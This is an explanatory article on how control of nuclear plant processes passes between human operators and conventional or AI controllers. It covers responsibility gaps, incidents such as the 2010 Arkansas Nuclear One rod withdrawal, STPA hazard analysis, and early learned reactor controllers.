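# Transferring control between human operators and AI systems in nuclear plants, and how responsibility gaps cause loss of control

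## What is handed over when control of a nuclear plant changes hands?

People and automatic equipment share the work of controlling the fission heat that a nuclear power plant turns into electricity. A handover happens when control of one of the plant's processes passes from a person to a machine, or back. Most handovers are routine. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, teaches a start-up procedure in which operators place the water level of the steam generators under automatic control. Other handovers happen because a controller has failed or the plant has moved outside the controller's design range. In either case, there can be an interval when one side has stopped controlling the process and the other has not properly started.

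That interval matters more as designers give machines more to do. In *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) expect controllers based on artificial intelligence (AI) to take a larger part in running plants, with a person still able to step in, but they do not expect fully autonomous plants soon. They argue that the essential test for high automation is whether control can pass between person and machine at an acceptable risk. Such a transfer is easiest to understand in conventional automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote by hand.

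### Reactor power, cooling and protection

In the reactor core, neutrons split uranium nuclei, and each split releases heat and more neutrons. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them in slows the reaction and pulling them out speeds it up. In one common design, either an automatic control system or an operator can move the rods, according to an NRC training manual. In large water-cooled reactors, the reaction also slows markedly as the reactor heats up, which gives operators time to deal with the cause. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role*, class this as an inherent safety characteristic because it works without any pump, signal or person.

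The NRC's *Pressurized Water Reactor Systems* (2003) describes how two water circuits remove heat from a pressurized water reactor. Water in the primary circuit carries heat from the fuel to the steam generators, where it boils the water of the secondary circuit. The steam drives the turbine, a condenser turns it back into water, and pumps return that water to the steam generators as feedwater. Feedwater therefore helps cool the reactor without touching the fuel. In a boiling water reactor, however, feedwater flows into the reactor vessel itself.

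Inserting the rods stops the chain reaction, but the fission products continue to decay and produce heat. A person or an automatic system must therefore still control the removal of this heat after a shutdown. In one Westinghouse design, valves dump steam into the condenser until a separate cooling system can take over (NRC, *Steam Generator Water Level Control System*, 1998). Reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox automatically maintain a minimum water level in the steam generators for the same purpose. This level is normally 24 inches, but it rises to 72 inches if all the reactor coolant pumps stop and the primary water has to circulate by natural convection (Bell, *Integrated Control System*, 1997).

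A nuclear plant has a control system, which keeps it at its intended operating state, and a protection system, which shuts the reactor down or starts safety equipment when a measurement passes a limit. The rapid shutdown is called a reactor trip, or scram. In the Westinghouse design, the control system is set to hold the water level in each steam generator at 44 percent of the instrument's scale at any power above 20 percent. The protection system trips the reactor if two of the three level channels on any steam generator read 21 percent.

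Engineers keep the two systems apart so that one fault cannot disable both. If a single device both positioned the feedwater valve and triggered the trip on low water, one fault could cut off the steam generator's water and prevent the trip. The engineering text *Safety System* gives this as the reason for isolating the systems wherever they meet. The separation is incomplete, however, because the neutron detectors outside the core and the steam generators' level instruments supply both systems, according to the NRC. NRC guidance also states that most research reactors and other non-power facilities pose little enough risk to do without this separation.

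*The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992), by an expert group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), observes that operators can typically switch ordinary automatic control to manual when they wish, but cannot do so with functions such as the scram. Operators can start a scram by hand but generally cannot take that function over from the automatic system, although the report notes that some designs let them adjust protection limits or veto an automatic action. Most handovers therefore involve the control system, with the protection system remaining as a second line of defence. The protection system can also fail, especially where one software fault affects several channels, and plants often have a back-up of a different design for such cases, as the IAEA has described elsewhere.

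### What the switch does

Control often changes hands at a small panel. The US Department of Energy's training handbook *Process Controls* describes a typical one, which has a switch between automatic and manual control.

In automatic mode, the operator turns a thumbwheel to choose a setpoint, the value at which the process should stay. The controller compares the setpoint with the measured value and sends a signal to a valve, pump or heater to reduce the difference. The operator watches a needle that shows the difference. In manual mode, the controller's calculation no longer affects the signal. The operator sets the signal by turning a knob, and has to judge whether that setting will produce the intended result.

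If the manual and automatic signals differ when the operator switches between them, the valve jumps, which can make the process swing and may damage the equipment. To avoid this, the panel has a "balance" position, in which the controller still drives the valve but the needle shows the gap between the two signals. The operator turns the knob until the gap is zero, then switches to manual. Before switching to automatic, the operator brings the measured value to the setpoint. Some stations match the signals automatically. The idle signal follows the active one, and after a switch to manual, the output stays constant until the operator presses a button.

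In what engineers call a bumpless transfer, the operator takes over a valve that is in the right position for that moment, but gets no explanation of why it is there or where it was going next.

Switching one panel to manual can also change what the rest of the automation does. The Babcock & Wilcox system that Bell describes coordinates the reactor, feedwater and turbine to produce a demanded electrical output. If an operator puts rod control in manual, the system enters a state called "track", in which the demand follows the generator's actual output instead of setting it. Feedwater control can then take over the regulation of average coolant temperature from the reactor side. If the feedwater controls are also in manual, the operator must hold the temperature instead. Another panel commands both reactor and feedwater, and putting it in manual cuts off the "runback" signals that automatically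 reduce power after important equipment is lost. An operator who takes over one panel may thus take on duties that are not labelled on it. Bell's system raises an alarm for the track state, and the manual and automatic lights on the main load panel come on together, but the operator must have learned what that combination means.

### Three duties and five levels

Mascherona and colleagues take three radiological hazards from the IAEA's safety principles: inadequate control of radiation exposure, inadequate confinement of radioactive material, and inadequate control of radioactive waste. Each hazard corresponds to a duty. Somebody or something must limit the doses people receive, keep radioactive material inside its barriers, and manage the waste.

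Reactor power and cooling are not on that list, but they affect everything on it. If the core produces heat faster than the coolant removes it, the fuel heats up and the metal cladding around it can fail. Fission products then enter the coolant and, if further barriers fail, the building and the environment. People receive radiation doses, and the plant has to manage contaminated water and debris. It therefore makes sense to count power and cooling among the safety functions, which must stay under control to prevent harm. The chain of events from a feedwater valve to a release is long, however, and the protection system exists to break it. Poor feedwater control more often leads to lost output. *Operational Challenges to Feedwater/Steam Generator Water Level Control*, by Thomas, Whaley and Federico, reports that poor feedwater control has long been among the industry's top causes of unplanned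 outages.

To locate the handover problem, Mascherona and colleagues sort automation into five levels.

| Level | Who controls the process | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Manual control | The person | Monitors, decides and acts |
| 2. Basic automation | The person | Decides and acts with the help of alarms, displays and trend analysis |
| 3. Intermediate automation (shared control) | Person and machine | Monitors the machine and can override it; intervenes on fallback triggers |
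| 4. High automation (supervisory control) | The machine | Supervises constantly; intervenes in an emergency or when the machine signals a request |
| 5. Full automation | The machine alone | Takes only strategic decisions, for instance about maintenance |

A fallback trigger is a condition that requires control to change hands, such as an exceeded safety margin, a fault in the automation, or operation outside the plant's design conditions.

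On this scale, Mascherona and colleagues find the takeover problem only at levels 3 and 4, where the person and the machine can each control the process and control can therefore pass between them. At levels 1 and 2 the person is always in control, and a display that gives poor advice has no control to give back. At level 5 the machine is always in control, and no operator stands by to take over.

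This is right for a process that stays at one level, with two qualifications. First, if a level 5 machine breaks down and the crew has to take over, that is still a handover, and a difficult one. The paper avoids this case by ruling out full autonomy for nuclear plants. Second, the levels fit single processes better than whole plants. Mascherona and colleagues write that shared control of hazardous processes such as the chain reaction has not yet arrived in the nuclear industry. Yet Bell's 1997 lesson plan describes control rods that move automatically until an operator switches them to manual, which looks a lot like level 3. An ordinary plant probably operates at several levels at once, one for each control loop.

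Experience with conventional loops is therefore relevant to AI, although the two are not the same. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* distinguishes automation, which follows prescribed rules, from autonomy, in which training on data determines when the system acts and what it does. On the plan's own scale, which runs from 0 to 4, a machine that decides under human supervision is at level 3, whereas Mascherona and colleagues place it at level 4.

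### Four meanings of responsibility

"Responsibility for the feedwater" can mean the task of controlling it now, the authority to act on it, the ability to do so successfully, or answerability for what happens. People don't distinguish these in everyday speech, which usually does no harm because one person has all four in a well-run control room. But a handover can transfer some of them without the others.

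The task is the plainest of them. At any moment either the controller or the operator is supposed to be adjusting the valve.

Authority is permission to decide. According to the IAEA group, the designer exercises authority through the automation, while the operating staff have the authority to make judgments as events unfold. The group called it a mistake to think that a machine in automatic has authority itself. A common design rule is that the human must have the final word. Inagaki and Sheridan dispute it as a general rule because people have limited capabilities and authority is linked to responsibility. They argue that whether the rule is correct depends on the context.

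Ability covers skill, information, working equipment and enough time. The Department of Energy requires that an operator be able to take over manually if a control system fails, but the IAEA group advised designers to avoid handing automated tasks back to people after a failure if they can. It argued that designers usually automate a task because it exceeds some human capacity, and that unused skills fade. Both positions can be right, because an operator may have the duty to take over but lack the ability through no fault of their own.

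Accountability applies after a harm, when somebody has to explain it and bear the consequences. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, treat accountability as separate from responsibility, authority and ability. An automated controller can perform a task, but only people and organizations can answer for it. Licensing law determines in advance part of what the operator must answer for.

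A responsibility gap is a period in which no person or machine both holds and carries out the duty to control a safety function. It may last only seconds and end without harm. An accountability gap exists when nobody can fairly be made to answer for a harm. Either can occur without the other. An operator who walks away from a panel leaves a responsibility gap, but it is clear who is to blame. If a controller works exactly as designed but causes harm in circumstances no one could have foreseen, there may be an accountability gap even though there was no responsibility gap.

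The term automation hazard comes from Mascherona and colleagues, who define it as an "inadequate transfer of responsibilities between the machine and human", in either direction, that leads to a temporary or permanent loss of control over radiological hazards. They count a takeover as inadequate if it is prolonged, spontaneous, incorrect or incomplete, and their hazard analysis also covers transfers that should have begun but did not. An automation hazard can occur without a responsibility gap, because control can also be lost when the person and the machine both act on the same process and work against each other.

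### One valve, four moments

Suppose a Westinghouse-type plant is running at 60 percent power with feedwater in automatic. The controller adds up two errors:

total error = (steam flow − feedwater flow) + (programmed level − measured level)

The controller moves the valve in response to this sum and its accumulated past values. If the steam-flow signal drifts low, the controller supplies too little water and the level begins to fall. The controller can no longer do its task, but nothing else has changed, and the panel still shows that it is in automatic mode.

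The operator notices and reports it, and the shift supervisor tells him to take manual control of the level. This gives him the authority to position the valve, but the controller is still positioning it. He takes over that task by turning the switch to balance, matching the signals and moving the switch to manual.

The operator may need more time before he is able to control the water level. He has to work out which instrument is wrong and how fast the level is actually changing, and the level itself can mislead him. When the turbine draws more steam, the water in the steam generator swells and the level rises for a while, even though the generator is losing water and needs more. The automatic system delays the level signal so that the flow signals dominate until the swell has passed. Under manual control that delay no longer helps, and an operator who trusts the rising level will close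 the feedwater valve when he should open it.

Answerability can be settled before or after control changes hands. The Department of Energy says that automatic controls "neither replace nor relieve the operator of the responsibility for maintaining the facility", so the operator was already answerable in a general sense before he touched the switch. The maintenance staff or the designers may have to answer for the drifting instrument, and an investigation might take weeks to establish whether they do.

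If another alarm draws the operator away just after he switches to manual, the valve stays where he left it. If the turbine then draws more steam, the water level falls and nobody corrects it, while the panel correctly shows that the switch is set to manual. This is a responsibility gap, but whether it is already an automation hazard depends on how strictly one reads the definition, because a low water level is a step toward losing control of a radiological hazard and not yet the loss itself.

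The level instruments span the top 8 feet of the steam generator's water column, so a drop from 44 percent to the trip point at 21 percent is only about 22 inches of water. If the level falls that far, the protection system trips the reactor whatever position the switch is in. The fuel still produces decay heat after the trip, so the steam generator still needs water.

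## How can a handover leave a safety function with nobody controlling it?

On 25 April 2010, Unit 1 of the Arkansas Nuclear One plant was returning to service after a refuelling outage. Operators were holding power at about 20 percent while technicians recalibrated the neutron detectors outside the core. A technician signed off a step that required the control rods to be in manual, but they were still in automatic. When the technicians disturbed an instrument reading, the rods withdrew for about 38 seconds, and power rose until the protection system tripped the reactor. Mascherona and colleagues give the incident, which involved conventional automation and no AI, as their example of an inadequate takeover.

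The plant's two measurements of reactor power disagreed. A heat balance, which calculates power from the heat the water carries away, gave about 20 percent, while the neutron detectors gave about 30 percent. Entergy's *Automatic Reactor Protection System Actuation that Resulted in a Reactor Trip* (2010), the operating company's report to the NRC, explains that staff had deliberately set the detectors' gain high for earlier low-power tests. The gain is the factor that converts a detector's signal into a power reading. A high setting is a precaution because it makes the protection system trip early, but the plant's procedures required recalibration once the two readings differed by more than 4 percent.

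Unit 1 is a Babcock & Wilcox reactor with an integrated control system (ICS) of the kind that Bell describes. The system compares the neutron reading with the power that has been selected for the reactor:

neutron error = indicated power − selected power

If the error is negative, the reactor appears to be producing too little power, and the system withdraws rods. This works as long as the reading matches the reactor's actual power, but during a calibration technicians lower the reading while the power stays the same. The procedure therefore told the technicians to have operators first put two panels in manual: the reactor demand station, which sets the power that the system aims for, and the rod control station, which determines whether the system or an operator moves the rods.

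The lead technician told a control room operator, "We are ready to place ICS to manual," and the operator replied, "ICS is in manual." The wording comes from Beaulieu's *IN Regarding 2003 Callaway Event* (2010), which contains a draft notice the NRC was preparing for other plants. The operator was right about the reactor demand station, but the rod control station was in automatic, as it normally would be at that stage. The technician signed off the step for both stations.

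The technicians corrected the first of four instrument channels and moved on to the second. The control system then received a reading well below the selected power and began to withdraw rods. Normally the withdrawal would have raised the reading to the selected power, and the rods would have stopped. A channel under test does not follow the reactor's power, which probably explains why the rods kept moving. The draft notice attributes the withdrawal to the change of gain, while Entergy places it at the moment a technician turned a switch on the second channel's test module, but in both accounts the control system responded to a drop in power that had not happened.

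Two of the four protection channels then tripped, which was enough to shut the reactor down. On one, the neutron reading had climbed from 30 to 49.55 percent, close to the 50 percent trip setting given in the NRC's *Event Notification Report for April 27, 2010* (2010). The other tripped because the extra heat had raised the coolant pressure. Actual power was lower than the neutron reading, at about 32 percent (49.55 × 19.5 / 30) if the uncorrected detectors were still reading high in the same proportion as before. The technicians had already corrected the channel that tripped on pressure, so its neutron reading would have been far from the limit. The cautious setting on the uncorrected channel probably made the shutdown happen sooner.

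The NRC issued its notice as Information Notice 2011-02 on 31 January 2011, according to its *Information Notices* list. Entergy's report agrees with the draft on the length of the withdrawal, the indicated power at the trip and the operator's reply.

During those 38 seconds, neither the control system nor the operators had effective control of reactor power. The control system had the task but was using a number that no longer matched the reactor's state. The operators had the authority to move the rods, but according to Beaulieu's draft they did not have time to finish diagnosing the withdrawal and correct it. The protection system ended this responsibility gap by inserting all the rods. No other safety system had to start, and Entergy judged the added risk of core damage insignificant. The event was not a full automation hazard, because the plant never lost control of a radiological hazard.

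### Finding unsafe handovers with STPA

An engineer looking only for broken parts would have found nothing at Arkansas. Mascherona and colleagues looked for this kind of hazard using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for identifying how each control action could be unsafe. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives directions for engineers starting to use it on a real project.

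STPA describes any controller, human or mechanical, with the same loop, in which the controller acts on a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its actions by applying a rule, the control algorithm, to a process model, which is its current picture of the process. This model consists of a person's beliefs or a machine's stored values. Thomas (2013) points out in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* that accidents often occur when the process model is wrong. In a spacecraft example from Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2024), a computer disables the thrusters while the craft is still in the air because its process model has the wrong value for the craft's location, even though the software does exactly what its designers specified.

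The method has four steps, which Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out in order. They are easier to follow when applied to Arkansas.

1. **Define the purpose of the analysis.** The analyst names the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and the boundary of the system. Here the loss might be damaged fuel, and the hazard an increase in reactor power that nobody intended. The boundary has to include the technicians, because they can change what the control system receives.
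2. **Model the control structure.** The analyst draws who controls what, with authority running downwards and feedback running back up. Supervisors direct operators, operators set the two panels, and the control system moves the rods. The neutron reading returns to the control system through the same instruments that the technicians are adjusting.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For each action, the analyst asks when it would be hazardous to leave it out, to take it at all, to take it too early, too late or out of order, or to stop it too soon. At Arkansas, the operator did not put the rod station in manual before the test began. From the technicians' side, the same event is an action out of order: they started the test before the rods were in manual.
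4. **Identify loss scenarios.** The analyst works out how a controller could come to act that way. The operator may have taken "ICS" to mean the demand station, seen that it was in manual and concluded that the request was already met. The technician then took the answer to cover both panels.

Entergy's investigation named failure to follow procedures as the main cause. The technician should have read the step word for word, and the operator should have checked the panels and had a colleague confirm them. Those criticisms are fair, but staff normally did this calibration twice a week, and people tend to shorten what they say during familiar work. In the fourth step, an STPA analyst would also ask why one name covered several panels with separate switches, and why nothing stopped the test from starting while the rods were in automatic.

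### Seven actions and how they fail

Mascherona and colleagues applied the method to an unspecified plant at levels 3 and 4 of their scale, where person and machine can both control the process. They began with seven control actions that any handover might need. The table gives the unsafe forms of each action they printed, and a dash means they printed none of that type.

| Control action | Not done | Done wrongly or in the wrong situation | Done too late or stopped at the wrong time |
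| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person watches for fallback triggers | Does not watch while the machine is in control | – | Keeps watching after a trigger has appeared, instead of taking over |
| Machine watches for fallback triggers, including its own faults | Does not check, or misses a trigger | Misinterprets a trigger, or checks for the wrong ones | Stops checking before the takeover has started or finished |
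| Machine requests a takeover | Makes no request although a trigger is present | – | Makes the request late, perhaps when the process is already in a phase that a person should control |
| Person asks for control back | Does not ask although a trigger is present | Asks without a trigger, in a phase that the machine should control | Asks late, or does not complete the takeover |
| Person takes over from the machine | Does not respond to a request when a critical trigger is present | Takes over without a trigger and without knowing the state of the process | – |
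| Person passes control to the machine | Keeps control in a phase that only the machine can control safely | Passes control although a trigger is present | – |
| Machine takes over from the person | Does not take over in such a phase, or when the person is inactive or incapacitated | – | Takes over late, after the phase has begun or the person has been inactive for some time |

Most of these failures depend on fallback triggers, which do nothing unless someone or something detects them. Having both the operator and the machine monitor for triggers is a safeguard only if they do so independently. If the operator relies on the machine to report its own faults, the only monitor is the machine that may be faulty.

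The paper prints only a fragment of its results, so the empty cells don't show that those failures are harmless. Some of the cells are easy to fill. A machine could request a takeover too early or too often, and operators might then learn to ignore its requests. It could take control from a competent operator who was sitting still because no action was needed. A person could pass control to a machine before bringing the process to its setpoint, and the machine would then start with a large correction.

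Operators can also take over control without meaning to. In March 2019, operators trying to adjust a generator's reactive power switched its automatic voltage regulator to manual by mistake, according to the NRC's *Lapses in Operator Fundamentals*. An operator who doesn't know they have taken over a task has no reason to start doing it.

An action that stops too soon can undo work already done. Beaulieu's draft describes an event from an earlier NRC notice in which a crew had inserted control rods until the reactor was no longer critical, meaning its chain reaction could no longer sustain itself. The crew delayed the rest of the insertion during a shift change, and the reactor unexpectedly became critical again. This handover was between people, but a machine could also leave such a task half done.

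The action in the last row of the table conflicts with another part of the scheme. Mascherona and colleagues write that at level 3 the human is always the fallback, but they also want the machine to take over when that person is incapacitated or when only the machine can control the process safely. In those situations the person can't be the fallback, so if the machine fails, the plant has to rely on its protection system or another crew member.

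A smaller ambiguity is whether the operator can take control back by overriding the machine or has to request it. If the machine has to release control first, there is a period when the operator has decided to act but cannot.

### Five kinds of gap

The table classifies failures by the action that went wrong, but for plant safety it is more useful to classify them by what is missing after the handover fails. Sometimes each side leaves control to the other, or both act at once. The side with control may lack the information, skill or authority to use it. The transfer may come too late, or nobody may take over a secondary duty when the main task is transferred.

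Suppose an automatic feedwater controller loses its water-level signal. Its designers expected an operator to take over in this case, so they programmed it to hold the valve still, switch to manual and light a lamp. But the electrical fault that cut the signal also lights a dozen other lamps, and the operator deals with the fault, assuming that feedwater is still in automatic. The mistake is hard to notice at first because the valve is still in the right position, as it would be under automatic control. When the turbine draws more steam, the valve needs to move, but the controller has stopped adjusting it and the operator doesn't know to take over.

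Double control, where an operator and an automatic system both act on the same variable, can be just as dangerous as no control. In a pressurized water reactor, a tank called the pressurizer keeps the coolant under pressure. Heaters raise the pressure, and a spray of cooler water lowers it. An operator might take manual control of the spray to lower the pressure but leave the heaters in automatic. As the pressure drops below the setpoint, the heaters come on and push it back up. The operator sees little effect and opens the spray further. Once the heaters reach full power, they can't offset any more spray, and the pressure suddenly falls much faster than the operator expects. If it falls far enough, the coolant can start to boil in the core. Although the operator and the heater controller are both acting on the pressure, neither controls it.

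In other cases it is clear who has control, but that person cannot exercise it properly. For example, suppose a rod controller has spent an hour gradually withdrawing the rods to offset xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons and builds up for some hours after a power reduction. An instrument fails and the operator takes over. The panel shows normal temperature and power but no history of rod movement, so the operator leaves the rods where they are. The xenon continues to build up, the reaction weakens and the coolant cools. The operator has the task and the authority but does not know about the earlier withdrawals, which would have prompted action. A lack of skill would have the same result, as would a lack of authority, for instance if the operator had to find a supervisor before moving the rods.

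Something similar happened at the Callaway plant in Missouri in October 2003, though without a handover from a machine. Operators tried to hold the reactor at about 8 percent power during a shutdown. Xenon was building up and an increase in steam flow was cooling the reactor, but the crew did not adjust the rods or the boron in the coolant to compensate. The coolant temperature fell by about 10 degrees Fahrenheit in half an hour. The operators then tripped the turbine, which warmed the coolant. The warming and the xenon together stopped the chain reaction, but the operators did not insert the control rods for almost two hours. According to Beaulieu's draft, the crew's training for the shutdown had not covered operation below 10 percent power.

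Whether the crew knew that the reaction had stopped is in dispute. *NRC acts on request to reopen Callaway investigation* (Stelzer, 2010) reports that Lawrence Criscione, a former senior reactor operator at Callaway, alleged that they failed to notice for more than an hour. In *Non-Concurrence Process*, an internal objection he filed as an NRC engineer, Criscione asked the agency to state in its draft notice whether any operator had recognized the shutdown before a low-range neutron instrument came on. The NRC official responsible for the notice declined. She replied that other plants needed to know what the operators did, and that knowing what they thought would not change how those plants responded.

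STPA gives a reason to side with Criscione on this point, because the remedy depends on the operators' process model, which is what they believed about the reactor's state. If they knew the reactor had shut down, the problem was their judgment or their procedures. If they did not know, the instruments may have contributed. Criscione suggested that heat and radiation from fission products can mask the loss of fission power at such low levels, but the NRC considered that explanation too speculative to include.

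A transfer can come so late that the new controller has everything needed to fix the problem except time. Suppose a feedwater pump is slowly wearing out. The automatic controller compensates by opening the valve further, from 50 percent to 70 and then to 95, which keeps the water level normal and hides the fault. The designers made low water level the fallback trigger, so the controller requests a takeover only when the valve is fully open and the level has begun to fall. The operator could solve the problem by starting another pump, but the water level would reach the trip point before that pump was running.

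The time window runs from the first sign that action is needed to the moment after which action no longer prevents the harm. A takeover succeeds only if

time to detect + time to transfer control + time to understand + time to act and take effect < time window

In the pump example, the time available to respond began when the valve first moved further than the steam flow could explain. Nobody was watching for that, so most of the time had passed before anyone noticed. At Arkansas the whole sequence lasted 38 seconds. Experiments on response times can show how much an operator can do in a period that short.

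A handover can transfer the main task correctly and still leave a secondary safety function with nobody controlling it. For example, a controller might pump slightly radioactive waste water through a filter and into a discharge pipe. In automatic mode, it sets the pump speed and closes the discharge valve if a radiation monitor reads high. When the filter begins to clog, an operator switches the controller to manual and slows the pump. In this design, the switch also disconnects the command to the valve, but the panel label lists only pump speed. The operator controls the pump correctly throughout, but an hour later the filter fails. The monitor reads high and an alarm sounds, yet the valve stays open, and radioactive water leaves the plant until somebody realizes they now have to close it by hand.

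The seven actions are weakest on this last kind of gap, because they treat control as a single thing that one side or the other holds. A generic list cannot show which duties depend on a particular switch. To find those duties, an analyst would have to trace every signal the switch affects.

Some real incidents fit more than one kind. At Arkansas, the failure began with a false belief about who had control, because the technician assumed an operator had taken the rods out of automatic. It became dangerous because the control system, which still controlled the rods, lacked correct information about the reactor.

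### Causes and untested assumptions

Mascherona and colleagues group the causes of unsafe handovers under the machine, the person and the interface between them. On the machine's side, feedback can be wrong, go to the wrong place or fail to arrive. Hardware can lose power, overheat, fail at random or suffer radiation damage. Software can have wrong requirements, become overloaded, prioritize less important tasks or treat sensor noise as meaningful. A person can trust the machine too much or too little, lack the training to interpret a trigger, or be distracted, tired or unwell. The interface can present information badly, or somebody may have blocked the view of a display or switched it off.

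Nearly all the machine-side causes that the paper attributes to AI also apply to conventional controllers. The wrong feedback at Arkansas is an example. The clear exception is incomplete training data, which can be a cause only if the controller learned from data. The list therefore gives good reason to worry about handovers in general, but much less reason to think that AI makes them worse.

It also leaves out much of what went wrong at Arkansas. Beaulieu's draft mentions a missing pre-job briefing, a lack of supervision, and the misunderstanding between the technician and the operator. The seven actions involve one person and one machine, but the critical exchange at Arkansas was between two people, one of whom was not operating the reactor. STPA can include such people, since the control structure in Thomas's slides has operations management above the human operator. An analysis of a real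 control room would need to add managers, maintenance staff and the next shift.

The analysis is generic and includes no actual panels, trip settings or time windows, so it can identify a late request as unsafe but cannot determine whether "late" means five seconds or an hour. It also gives no probabilities, so it cannot show which failures deserve the most attention. Mascherona and colleagues allow for adding a probabilistic analysis where one is required.

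They assume that AI is suitable for the task in principle. They acknowledge that they rely on current knowledge of what AI can do and may not have found every cause. They have not tested the scheme on a real plant, and they propose to try it next on the automated start of a reactor.

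## What changes when the machine has learned its control rules?

An engineer can write a conventional controller's rule on one line, such as the sum of two errors that sets the position of a feedwater valve. A learned controller's rule instead comes from training, which adjusts the numbers inside a program, often millions of them, until its commands give good results. The program may learn from recorded or simulated examples, or by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in a simulator that scores each outcome.

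Engineers use learned controllers because fixed rules don't work well for some processes. The standard industrial controller, PID, responds to the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing, and engineers have to retune it when the process changes. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and ventilation control, cites a chemical reactor with shifting behaviour, where PID control failed to hold the target concentration but controllers trained by reinforcement learning followed it quickly and accurately. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) recalls a tank in the chemical industry whose level a PID controller could not handle. Bye reports that a learned controller worked perfectly once trained, and asks what a nuclear plant would require before using one like it.

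### How much control AI has now

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a commercial power reactor run by a learned controller. Plants mostly use AI to help their staff. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), quoting IEEE Spectrum, reports that nearly all of the 94 American reactors had the chance to adopt AI in their operations in 2026, and that most did. One product is NIVA (Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant), which the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched in August. An assistant that answers questions from plant documents can mislead the person in control, but it doesn't control the reactor itself.

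Anomaly monitoring comes a little closer to control, because a warning could prompt a takeover. The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, describes in *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* how regulators, operators and developers together examined a system that checks live plant data for inconsistencies. The case was hypothetical, and no plant installed the system as part of the exercise.

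The clearest example of a learned controller acting on a real reactor comes from PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. According to Idaho National Laboratory's July release, *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026), a team first adjusted the reactor's power from Idaho through an automatic "digital control loop", which was apparently not learned, and then added a model trained by reinforcement learning. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) gives the same sequence. The system smoothed out small fluctuations and held power steady, and nobody at the reactor moved a control rod by hand. Neither the laboratory nor the magazine reports how long the learned stage lasted, how closely it held power, or whether an operator ever took control back from it.

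Theos, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*, explain that the reactor's control system sends measurements out through a data diode, a device that lets information travel only one way. Commands from the outside computers go to a separate test rig in the reactor pool, so the learned model did not command the reactor's own rods. In the rig, a motor moves an auxiliary rod containing indium foil. Moving this rod has a small effect on the chain reaction. The team can drive it with PID control, reinforcement learning, or predictive control, in which a program simulates the results of possible moves before choosing one.

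Idaho National Laboratory has much larger plans under the name Prometheus. Power Magazine's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on ‘PROMETHEUS’ AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* quotes the laboratory's director, John Wagner, telling a congressional hearing in January 2026 that AI would operate the planned reactor "with minimal human intervention". Idaho National Laboratory (2026), announcing a partnership with the chip maker Nvidia a month later, described "human-in-the-loop workflows" instead. The two descriptions could divide control between operators and the AI quite differently, and the handover problem depends on which one the designers follow. The US Department of Energy selected Prometheus in July for $60 million over three years, subject to negotiation, according to World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (2026).

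China has a comparable plan for an accelerator-driven nuclear energy system called ADANES, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented in Shanghai in July. Zaremba (2026), in *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?*, relays a China Daily report that the system's AI design has five layers, including one for "physical-system control" and another for "continuous evolution". This is weak evidence about how the plant would work, but it suggests that the planners want software that both controls equipment and keeps changing.

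Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, trained a small language model with 360 million parameters to write control-rod commands for requested changes in power. A reactor simulator carried out each command, and a run succeeded if the final power fell within a set tolerance of the target. They tested the model in 2,000 runs for each training size. The final power was within 1 percent of the target in 6 percent of runs after training on 1,000 scenarios, and in 92 percent after training on 100,000. The larger training set also eliminated errors above 10 percent in the test runs.

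Each run tested one command under normal conditions, and the study did not cover faulty sensors. Lee and colleagues present the model as a possible part of a larger safety arrangement. They also write that the nuclear industry has systematically kept machine learning out of actuation, meaning the movement of equipment.

A newer study, *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), uses a conventional controller, although its opening sentence mentions AI. It simulates a microreactor with a nominal output of 100 kilowatts, whose power depends on rotating drums that absorb neutrons on one side. The program tries thousands of possible drum movements on a simplified physical model of the reactor, applies the first move of the best sequence, and then repeats the calculation. The neutron data come from curves fitted to hundreds of detailed simulations, but nobody trained the control rule itself.

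Grosvenor and colleagues intend to add learned models that propose drum movements. A separate physics calculation would test about 100 variations of each proposal and could block it before any command reached a drum. They classify this check as a research target, so the study shows what a safeguard might look like but doesn't measure how well it works.

### Starting from the valve's present position

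On the panel that the Department of Energy describes, the operator prevents a valve from jumping by matching two signals before turning the switch. A digital controller can do the matching with arithmetic. Take a proportional-integral controller, which is PID without the rate term:

u = Kp·e + I

Here u is the commanded valve position, e is the error (the setpoint minus the measured level), and Kp is a fixed gain. I is a running total of past errors, multiplied by a second gain.

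Suppose an operator has taken over and is holding the valve at 40 percent. The level is steady, 5 points below the setpoint. With Kp = 2, the proportional term is 10. The integral term, I, was 30 when the operator took over, but the designers forgot to stop it from accumulating, and it has grown by 2.5 points a minute, reaching 45 after six minutes. The controller's output is now 10 + 45 = 55 percent, so if the operator switches back to automatic, the valve jumps by 15 points.

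The remedy is to overwrite the running total at the moment of the switch:

I = u_manual − Kp·e = 40 − 10 = 30

The first automatic command is then 10 + 30 = 40 percent, where the operator left the valve. Since the level is still low, I starts growing again and the valve opens gradually. This works because I is the valve position the controller would command if the error were zero, so setting it from the operator's valve position gives the controller a sensible starting point.

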